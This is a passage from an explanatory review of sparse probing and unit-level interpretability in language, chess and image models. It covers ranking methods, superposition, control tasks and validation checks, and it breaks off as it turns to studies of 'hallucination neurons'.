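Dalvi and colleagues used their elastic-net probes to compare many concepts in recurrent networks trained to translate or predict the next word. For each category, they counted the top units that together made up 25 per cent of the total weight. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units each. The mark at the end of a sentence, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions took fewer than ten each, and the names of months only a couple. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a difference between closed classes, which have a short, fixed list of members, and open classes, which keep gaining new ones.

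Some of the top units were easy to interpret. Of the ten words that most activated one of them, nine were months and the tenth was "presidential". Another responded to "no", "not", "nothing" and similar words, but also to "appeal". A third was strongly positive for present-tense English verbs, such as "supports", and strongly negative for past-tense verbs, so its sign distinguished the two tenses.

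The difference between open and closed classes may reflect individual words more than grammar. A closed class has few members, so a handful of units that respond to particular words can cover it. Giving each English word its most frequent part of speech was right 91.6 per cent of the time, while the probe on the translation model reached 93.5 per cent. Most of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from recognising words.

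Units at the bottom of the ranking were also informative. A new probe on the top tenth of the translation model's units labelled 89.1 per cent of English words correctly, and one on the bottom tenth labelled 80.6 per cent correctly. In the language model, the figures were 85.8 and 62.4 per cent. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely. The difference might also arise because their translation models processed each sentence in both directions, while their language models processed it in only one.

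They also ranked units without labels, by how closely each unit's activity matched that of some unit in a separately trained copy of the network. Setting the top 50 units in this ranking to zero, 2.5 per cent of the total, cut the translation score by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. Setting the bottom 50 to zero cut it by half a point. Removing the top units for part of speech hurt translation less than removing the top units in the label-free ranking, so the units that best predict a grammatical category were not the ones that mattered most for translation.

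Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to three transformer language models (BERT, XLNet and T-ELMo) and a recurrent one (ELMo). They added units from the top of the ranking one per cent at a time, retraining the probe each time, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a probe trained on all units. The table gives the number of units they needed.

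| Task | BERT (9,984 units) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Type of meaning, such as place or event | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Division into phrases | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Syntactic role | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

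Each number covers all the labels in a task, so the 400 units in the first row are the total for all parts of speech. BERT and XLNet needed the same total, but XLNet had fewer top units for each label, so its labels shared fewer of them. The two deeper tasks, which depend on sentence structure, required more units in every model. But much of that difference comes from the strict criterion. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of two points instead of half a point, the number for syntactic role in T-ELMo fell from 2,365 to 716, and all four models needed between 675 and 734 units.

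One way to test whether probes are memorising words is to give each word an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict it. A probe on all of BERT's units got about 82 per cent of these labels right, while a probe on 400 selected units got about 64 per cent. The smaller probe still predicted real parts of speech almost as well as the full one. A smaller probe therefore has less capacity to learn the task by itself, which is one of the better arguments for sparse probes.

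The rankings were much more useful for some tasks than for others. With four fifths of BERT's units set to zero and no retraining, the probe correctly identified 90 per cent of parts of speech from the top-ranked fifth and 28 per cent from a random fifth. For syntactic role the figures were 75 and 71 per cent, so a random fifth worked almost as well. Later studies question whether such rankings put the right units first. In the three transformers, the units were coordinates of the residual stream, so some of the spread of information across units may come from where the activations were measured.

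### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models learn from human text, so we would expect to find human concepts in them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used L1 probes to look for human chess concepts in its network. Each of the network's 20 layers outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. The concepts included the terms in the scoring formula used by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and 116 other concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops. For yes-or-no concepts, the probes had the form of a logistic regression but minimised squared error instead of logistic loss.

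Sparse probes could predict many concepts from a small fraction of AlphaZero's units, and their predictions improved as training went on. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with accuracy that rose from layer to layer. A second training run gave similar results. McGrath and colleagues consider it striking that so few units were enough, and infer that units specialise in ways that partly match human concepts.

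A low score was harder to interpret. The probes did worse on Stockfish's combined measure of threats than on specific threats, such as the possible capture of a queen. AlphaZero might evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or its representation of them might be too distributed for a probe with a sparsity penalty to find. In a hypothetical example from McGrath and colleagues, one of the 256 channels marks the square on which the opponent's queen can be captured. This code is simple, but it occupies 64 units, one for each square. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the probe keeps only the units for squares where such captures are common and misses captures on the other squares.

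Sparsity was sometimes informative in itself. The difference between the players' piece counts is a simple sum over the squares of the input, so a dense probe could calculate it directly from the input. The sparse probe could predict it only after the network was trained, and did so better in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes the difference compactly. Here the sparse probe measured how few units hold the information, which a dense probe cannot do.

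A probe trained to predict one concept can end up partly detecting another. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's "overall score" made its largest errors, 12 had estimates that favoured White more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until such an exchange is over, so it doesn't need to score the position halfway through. The probe had apparently relied partly on something closer to "can take the queen".

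### Combinations of filters for visual concepts

Image classifiers raise the same problem of position, since each filter detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, avoided it by giving each filter one weight for the whole image. They used over 60,000 images with labels for 1,189 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They mainly studied AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each concept, they compared the best single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer.

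The combination did at least as well for 85 to 90 per cent of concepts, depending on the layer, at detecting whether an image contained the concept. For marking the right pixels, the range was 76 to 92 per cent. Most of the exceptions had very few training images. To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept those with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for them. Recognition accuracy levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and about 50 for most other categories. For marking pixels, 16 filters were enough for objects, while colours needed 128. The number therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. Later work has nevertheless kept 16 as a standard setting. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, uses a 16-filter version of the method as a baseline.

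Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts shared filters. One filter in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests a broader concept that the labels did not include. Some sharing was inevitable in the first layer, which has only 64 filters for the 682 concepts with pixel labels, an average of about 11 concepts per filter. But the sharing was very uneven. About 15 per cent of first-layer filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in the later layers were not the best choice for any.

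In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained *k*-sparse probes to detect the concept "snake" and a texture pattern in a newer classifier, ResNet-18. Probes using only a few units could partly predict both concepts, but did much worse than probes using all the units. They also traced which training images most affected the probes' predictions. For the sparse snake probes, nearly all of these images had a honeycomb texture resembling scales, so the selected units may have detected scales more than snakes.

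### A unit for French

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is the broadest of these studies. It covers over 100 concepts in ten categories, from the language of a text to facts about people. It tests seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 feed-forward units. All seven were trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing them shows what changes with size.

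The clearest single units responded to context, meaning a property of most tokens in a passage. Several models had a unit that was active almost only in French text. The probe had used averages over each passage, so the researchers also recorded the unit's activation on every token to check that it did not respond only to French nouns. Other units responded to particular programming languages. One unit in the billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although the word occurs in many programming languages. The researchers suggest that such units help the network handle words whose meaning depends on context.

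To test whether the models used these units, researchers fixed one at zero on every token and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that come next. In the smallest model, removing the French unit raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely changed it on text in other languages. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model used the unit, and mainly for French.

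In the largest model, removing one such unit raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent, a fortieth of the effect in the smaller model. The largest model has 43 times as many units, so it may spread the recognition of French across more of them, or it may have other ways of recognising French that compensate when the unit is removed. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be misleading to say that the largest one stores French in the selected unit.

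The context units also had exceptions. The French unit responded to French names in non-French text, and many of the code units were inactive in comments. The researchers think these units are probably monosemantic but stress that this is hard to prove, partly because rare exceptions are easy to miss.

### Three units for "social security"

The results for common phrases were very different. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. The researchers probed for 21 such phrases, using the negative examples described earlier, in which only one of the two words appears. For each phrase, they found many units in the early layers that separated it almost perfectly from these negatives.

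A much larger sample of text showed that the same units responded to many unrelated phrases. One unit in the smallest model was active for "prime factors" and for part of the phrase "International Covenant". Looking only at the strongest activations would have been misleading in a different way, because in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of that unit's top 20 were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

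Three units in one layer of the billion-parameter model together detected the phrase "social security". All three were active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of the words was present. Each also responded to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differed from unit to unit. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. The researchers believe this was the first example of superposition among the units of a real language model.

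In a simplified version of such a code, each phrase activates three units with a strength of 1, and no two phrases share more than one unit. The activations of a phrase's three units then add up to 3 when that phrase is present and to at most 1 when any other phrase is present. A layer of the billion-parameter model has 8,192 units, which form about 33.6 million pairs. Each phrase uses three pairs that no other phrase can use, so the layer could represent up to 11 million phrases. Each unit would respond to about 4,000 of them. If all the phrases were equally common, a probe for one phrase that used a single unit would be right about once in 4,000 positive predictions, while a probe that used all three of the phrase's units would make no mistakes.

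The code works because a token can end only one two-word phrase at a time. If several phrases could be present at once, three of them might each activate a different one of the "social security" units, and the sum would be 3 even if "social security" were absent. In the toy network with three concepts in two units, the readings failed for the same reason when all the concepts were present. French text is less suited to superposition. It can occur with many other properties, and the evidence for it builds up gradually over many words, so interference would do more harm. The researchers propose that French has its own unit for this reason and because knowing the language is important.

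### Signs of superposition in the early layers

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also derives what the weights of such a code might look like. Take *n* concepts that never occur together and place their directions at equal distances around a circle, each with length *α*. When concept *i* is present, the network's reading of concept *j* is

ReLU(*α*² cos(2π(*i* − *j*)/*n*) + *b*).

The reading should be 1 for the concept that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbours on the circle, which requires

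*α*² + *b* = 1 and *α*² cos(2π/*n*) + *b* = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *α*² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/*n*)), and therefore *b* = 1 − *α*². For five concepts, *α*² is 1.4 and *b* is −0.4. For 100 concepts in the same two dimensions, *α*² is 507 and *b* is −506. Packing in more concepts thus requires larger weights and a more negative bias *b* to cancel the interference.

The researchers looked for this combination by multiplying the length of each unit's incoming weights by its bias. In all seven models it was much stronger in the early layers, roughly the first quarter, where they had also found the units for phrases. They call the evidence suggestive because the formula describes only how to store concepts in fewer dimensions, while units also have to compute them. Something else could also produce the same weights.

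Units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, for example if a network encodes its concepts at an angle to the unit axes. Two arguments count against that explanation for the phrases. First, there are more common phrases and names than units, so a model that recognises most of them has to use some units for more than one. Second, the 50 best units in an early layer predicted the phrases better than the 50 best coordinates after the layer's axes were randomly mixed, so the unit axes did have some meaning. But the study never listed more concepts than there were units, so its case for superposition still rests partly on the first argument.

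### What changes with the size of the model

To see how scale affects sparsity, the researchers trained probes on between one and 256 units for every concept and model. On average, larger models needed fewer units for the same accuracy, but the effect differed greatly between concepts. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew. Those of parts of speech and phrases hardly changed, and those of some of the simplest properties of the text, such as capitalisation, were more concentrated in the smallest models.

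*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* offers two explanations with opposite effects. Larger models have room for rarer concepts, so a fact that had no unit of its own in a small model may get one in a large model. But a larger model may also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one unit for words in capital letters, while a large model might have separate units for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. The probe for "all capitals" would then need more units in the large model, even though each unit had a clearer meaning. So the number of units in a sparse probe is not a simple measure of how orderly a network is. All seven models studied come from one family, and the largest is far smaller than current models.

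### Superposition, union or conjunction

When one unit predicts a concept poorly and several predict it well, there are at least three possible explanations. The first is superposition. A network might encode "athlete" with several polysemantic units, as it does "social security". The second is that the concept is a union of narrower ones. The network might instead have a separate unit for each type of athlete, such as baseball players and basketball players. The third is that the concept is a conjunction of broader ones. For "living female footballer", a network could have one unit for living people, one for women and one for football.

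| How the network encodes the concept | Units active on one positive example | What else activates each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | All of them | Unrelated things, different for each unit |
| Union | Usually one, which varies between examples | Little else |
| Conjunction | All of them | Other members of a broader class, such as women |

Checking which units are active together can identify a union, because a baseball player activates the baseball unit but not the basketball unit. It cannot distinguish superposition from a conjunction, because all the units are active at once in both cases. Precision and recall can also identify a union but cannot distinguish the other two. If five types of athlete are equally common, a unit for one type has 100 per cent precision for "athlete" but 20 per cent recall. In a conjunction of three independent properties, each true of half the people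 in the dataset, each unit has 100 per cent recall and 25 per cent precision. Units in superposition have a similar pattern of precision and recall, and all the units for phrases in the study had higher recall than precision.

Telling superposition from a conjunction requires looking at what else activates each unit when the concept is absent. A conjunction is more likely if the other phrases share an obvious theme, such as women or football, and superposition is more likely if they are unrelated. This test depends on human judgement about what belongs together, and a unit can easily fit a different theme from the expected one. The study found units for five types of athlete, but their average activation on each token showed that most responded to any word related to the sport, and the unit for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

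A probe on a single layer also misses any concept that the network assembles from units in several layers. Arora and colleagues have since traced sparse circuits of units that run across layers. The network may also not rely on the units a probe selects. The researchers found units that predicted people's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive, but removing these units one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. Other units may have duplicated the information, or an earlier layer may already have retrieved the fact.

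For some concepts, no small set of units was enough. The researchers tried to predict whether a factual statement was false, hoping to find a unit for falsehood. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving as they added units, until it reached 90 per cent with about 1,024. They suspect that even this probe was detecting signs of confusion at an unexpected ending to the sentence, rather than falsehood.

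## Tests of whether the top-ranked units are the right ones

Researchers usually check a ranking of units by training a probe on the top *k* and measuring its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy shows that those units are enough for prediction, but not that lower-ranked units would do worse. Fan and colleagues tested this on parts of speech in BERT, using equal numbers of positive and negative words, so guessing would be right half the time. A probe trained on 30 units drawn at random from the 768 in a layer was right 81 per cent of the time. With 100 random units, accuracy rose to 92 per cent. Probes trained on the top 100 units from each of four rankings were right between 95 and 98 per cent of the time.

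The check is also circular if the same probe produces and evaluates the ranking. A low score could mean that the ranking is bad or that this kind of probe is a poor fit for the activations, and a high score is just as ambiguous.

### Crossing rankings with probes

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these two factors by giving each probe the rankings that other methods had produced. They studied 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and number, in nine languages. Their main model was M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT with 768 residual-stream coordinates per layer. They used three layers, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and compared three rankings:

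- The linear ranking sorts units by their average absolute weight in an elastic-net probe.
- The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe that assumes the activations for each label follow a bell curve. It starts with the most predictive unit and keeps adding whichever unit helps most alongside those already chosen.
- The mean-difference ranking, which they introduced under the name Probeless, needs no probe. The score of unit *j* is Σ |*q*ⱼ(*z*) − *q*ⱼ(*z*′)|, where *q*ⱼ(*z*) is its mean activation on words with label *z* and the sum covers all pairs of labels. For past and present tense, this is just the difference between two means.

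Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, so that the worst units came first, and added a random order. They trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the first *k* units of each of the seven orders, for *k* up to 150.

A probe can beat another despite using a worse ranking of units, so accuracy does not reliably measure the quality of a ranking. Probes with a good ranking always beat those with a random or reversed ranking in slightly less than half of the 156 combinations. In many others, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed units than the linear probe did with its own top units. In some cases, the Gaussian probe failed because few informative units followed a bell curve, and the linear probe beat it even when using random or reversed units.

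Comparing rankings with the same probe is fairer. With few units, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own, but with many units its own ranking was better. The mean-difference ranking usually gave lower accuracy than both. In most combinations, each probe was most accurate with a ranking's top units, less accurate with random units, and least accurate with the reversed ranking, so all three methods found informative units. The three top-100 lists also overlapped more than expected by chance in every combination, since three random lists of that length would have fewer than two units in common.

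### Control tasks

Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed the control task, the test described earlier that uses arbitrary word labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives percentages for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

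| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. On ELMo's second layer, a linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4) than on the first. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognise. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking once *k* was large enough.

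Limiting the number of units reduces memorisation. In the earlier BERT results, when Durrani and colleagues kept only the selected units, selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7 for parts of speech (400 units) but only from 7.3 to 15.1 for syntactic role (1,500 units). A yes-or-no probe on three units has only three weights and a constant to adjust, so it can hardly memorise thousands of words. Limiting the units therefore addresses the worry about memorisation well when *k* is small, but only partly when a concept takes hundreds of units.

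Restricting the probe to the 400 top-ranked units doesn't validate the ranking, because 400 random units would restrict it just as much. The search for units can also overfit. Among thousands of units, some will match arbitrary control labels fairly well by chance, especially in a small dataset. To detect this, a researcher has to repeat the whole selection on the control labels, not just retrain the final probe.

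*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best model is one that memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on control tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry information about which word is present, so the network supplies part of what the control task requires.

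The control also has to account for shortcuts in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore built controls by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' area under the curve exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

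A selected unit can have high selectivity without encoding the property. For example, a unit that responds to accented letters would predict French well and random labels badly, but it would not encode French. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion for a selected unit.

### Information the network uses

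Antverg and Belinkov tested which rankings pick units that the network uses. They changed the top-ranked units while M-BERT was running and examined the words it predicted, for English, Spanish and French.

Setting units to zero told them little. They could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. They had more success moving the units towards another label. To change present tense to past, they replaced each selected activation with

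*h*ⱼ + *α*ⱼ (*q*ⱼ(past) − *q*ⱼ(present)),

where *α*ⱼ falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the bottom one. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". Predicting "prepared" did not count. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 units of the mean-difference ranking produced the intended change in 37 per cent of predictions, while zeroing the same units produced it in none.

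The table shows the success rate in layer 2 at the point where changing more units stopped helping. The number of units changed is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
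| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |

The mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of the experiment's 24 combinations of attribute, language and layer, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The mean-difference ranking had usually come last in the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best in those tests for small sets of units, did worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a network encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

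The general conclusion is sound, but the size of the mean-difference ranking's lead is less certain because the intervention favours it. Each unit is shifted by a multiple of its difference in means, and this ranking selects the units with the largest differences. Shifting its top 50 units therefore tends to change the activations more than shifting the top 50 from another ranking. A unit with a small difference hardly moves, so the experiment can't show how much the network depends on it. A shift of up to eight times the normal difference may also push units well outside their usual range. In the Spanish gender example, a further 12 per cent of predictions went wrong in an unintended way.

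The lead was smaller in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where the mean-difference ranking did better in 11 combinations, the linear ranking did better in eight, and they tied in five. In three single-language models, the mean-difference ranking was again ahead in most cases.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the individual outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. One score measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about the label, and the other measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls when the researchers set that output to zero. The two can rank the same outputs differently because only the second involves changing the model.

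### Agreement between rankings

Fan and colleagues had no list of correct units to check against, so they assumed that a unit is more likely to be informative if many ranking methods select it. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Antverg and Belinkov had not used one of these, intersection over union, which divides the number of words that both activate the unit strongly and belong to the concept by the number that do at least one.

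The table gives results for parts of speech in BERT. Overlap is the number of units that two methods' lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. It is averaged over the other methods and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 units. The study did not report probe accuracy for two of the methods.

| Ranking method | Probe accuracy with the top 30 units | Average overlap with other methods |
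|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 92% | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | – | 0.258 |
| L1 | 93% | 0.240 |
| L2 | 95% | 0.177 |
| Intersection over union | 91% | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | – | 0.086 |
| Random | 81% | 0.021 |

The mean-difference, elastic-net and L1 rankings had many top units in common. In one comparison, mean difference shared 66 per cent of its units with the elastic net and 55 per cent with L1. L2 shared at most 29 per cent with any other method, although its units gave the most accurate probes. The Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any other. In BERT's last layer, the L1 and elastic-net rankings agreed less with the others than in the middle of the network, while the agreement for mean difference changed little.

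Fan and colleagues consider the agreement between such different methods significant, and they call mean difference the most reliable of them. They also acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one. The leading methods may partly be such a lobby. The elastic net includes the L1 penalty, and when half the examples are positive, the first unit to enter an L1 probe is the one with the largest difference in means. Mean difference, the L1 probe and the elastic net therefore all start from much the same quantity.

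Different methods can also agree on the wrong units. In the earlier decoy example, both mean difference and L1 would rank the decoy first. If a concept is spread thinly over every unit, rankings from the same dataset will pick up the same chance differences and agree on an arbitrary list. Disagreement can be more useful. For example, if L1 and L2 choose very different units, several correlated units may carry the same signal.

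### Which concept fits a unit

So far the question has been which units fit a given concept, but we can also ask which concept best fits a given unit. A unit can correctly rank first for French even if the concept it fits best is Romance languages.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for matching units with concepts. They took correct labels and either removed half the positive ones at random or added random positives until there were twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Accuracy and the difference in means were among those that failed.

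The failures mostly involved rare concepts. Suppose French and Spanish each make up 1 per cent of a dataset. One unit outputs 1 on both languages and 0 on everything else, and another outputs 1 only on French. For the label "French", the first unit's difference in means is 0.99 and the second's is 1, so the two would score almost the same in a mean-difference ranking, even though their F1 scores are 0.67 and 1.

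The choice of data also affects which concept best matches a unit. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this effect in image classifiers by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement. They found the unit's best-matching concept in each dataset and counted how often each concept came up. They then gave the unit a set of concepts, adding them from the most frequent down until the set accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. With NetDissect, an established matching method, the most frequent concept was the best match in 91 per cent of runs on average in one classifier and only 28 per cent in another.

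The study also gives two mathematical guarantees. One limits the gap between a concept's measured match and its match on unlimited data of the same kind. With *N* images and |*C*| candidate concepts, every measured accuracy is, with probability 1 − *δ*, within

√(log(2|*C*|/*δ*) / (2*N*))

of its true value. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and *δ* = 0.05, this is 2.3 percentage points, so the chosen concept is at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate. For the area under the ROC curve, the margin also depends on how common the concept is. If one image in 1,000 shows it, the margin is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is useless. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it is also one of the scores that failed the earlier tests.

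The other guarantee concerns the probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that this concept is among the candidates and matches the unit better than every other candidate by a clear margin. A polysemantic unit may not meet either condition. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse one dataset, so the probability is less reliable than the counts. Neither guarantee covers whether the network uses the unit for that concept or whether other units also encode it. Stability selection is the closest equivalent for the original question of which units fit a concept.

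### Checks on a list of units

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) combines several of these tests for elements of Python in the model OpenCoder-1.5B. To find units for the "for" loop, Wilam compared each unit's mean activation on "for" in a loop with its mean activation on the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. He divided the difference by the unit's usual variation on ordinary code. He then generated a second set of prompts to see how much the results changed, shuffled the labels to see what results chance alone would produce, and ran the same prompts through an untrained copy of the network.

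The studies in this section jointly support the following checks on a list of selected units.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on random sets of equal size | Crediting the ranking with accuracy that almost any units would give |
| Test each ranking with more than one kind of probe | Mistaking a good probe for a good ranking |
| Repeat the selection and training on control labels | Selecting units, or fitting a probe, that would match arbitrary labels just as well |
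| Repeat the selection on newly collected data | Naming units that stood out by chance |
| Compare rankings that rest on different assumptions | Overlooking correlated units that one method leaves out |
| Score each unit with F1 or correlation, and include closely related negatives | Giving a unit a name that is too broad or too narrow |
| Change the units inside the network, and change random units for comparison | Assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can read |

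## Changing the activity of selected units: the case of hallucination neurons

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, a failure known as hallucination. In December 2025, *H-Neurons* reported that a tiny fraction of a model's feed-forward units, usually under 0.1 per cent, could predict these failures, and that turning the same units up or down changed the model's behaviour. The researchers called them hallucination neurons. Other groups repeated parts of the work in 2026 with new data, new models and stricter controls, so this claim has been tested more than most claims about the effects of changing units selected by a sparse probe.

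### Finding the units

The researchers first collected examples of reliably right and reliably wrong answers by giving six models questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampling ten answers to each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 it answered incorrectly all ten times, leaving out questions that drew responses such as "I don't know".

This filter removes lucky guesses, but it also means the true and false answers come from different questions. A unit that responds to obscure subjects would separate the two groups well even if it had nothing to do with making things up. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing attempts at the same question.

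The probe used each unit's contribution to its layer's output instead of its raw activation. If *v*ⱼ is the vector of outgoing weights by which the layer multiplies the activation *h*ⱼ, and *y* is the layer's whole output, the contribution of unit *j* is

|*h*ⱼ| × ‖*v*ⱼ‖ / ‖*y*‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. An activation of 0.5, with outgoing weights of length 2 and a layer output of length 10, gives a contribution of 0.1. A very active unit with tiny outgoing weights gets a low score, as it should. But the score ignores the sign of the activation, so the probe cannot distinguish a unit at 0.5 from the same unit at −0.5, although the two push the layer's output in opposite directions.

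Another language model marked the tokens that contained the answer, such as a person's name. The researchers averaged each unit's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response, so each response supplied two rows of data. Only the answer tokens of false answers were positive examples. The negative examples were the answer tokens of true answers and the remaining tokens of all responses, which helps exclude units that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary sentence structure.

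They then fitted an L1 probe and kept the units with positive weights. They chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's score on TriviaQA with the selected units switched off. Including the TriviaQA score favours units whose removal does little harm to that score, so if the model still answers trivia questions without them, that is partly because of how the researchers chose them.

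The table shows the percentage of responses that the probes classified correctly, with the result for an equal number of random units in brackets.

| Model | Selected units per million | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
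| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On TriviaQA, probes using the selected units scored 14 to 20 points higher than probes using random ones, and most of that advantage remained on biomedical questions, which were not in the training data. The last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name, so any confident answer is false. Five of the six probes did well on these questions, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a probe using random units, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the results as robust in every scenario.

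Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward units, so 20 per million is roughly nine units. Doing better than nine random units shows that the ranking is useful, but it is weak evidence that the information is concentrated in the selected units. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of units used to predict false answers to medical questions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Selected units did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and the difference disappeared by about 300 units. Probes on 500 random units from a single layer had an area under the curve (0.5 is chance) of 0.763 to 0.859, depending on the model. This was within 0.007 of the best probe for each model, and better than a probe on the whole layer, which probably overfitted. In these models, the information that predicts a false answer is spread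 across the layer.

### What suppression, amplification and random controls test

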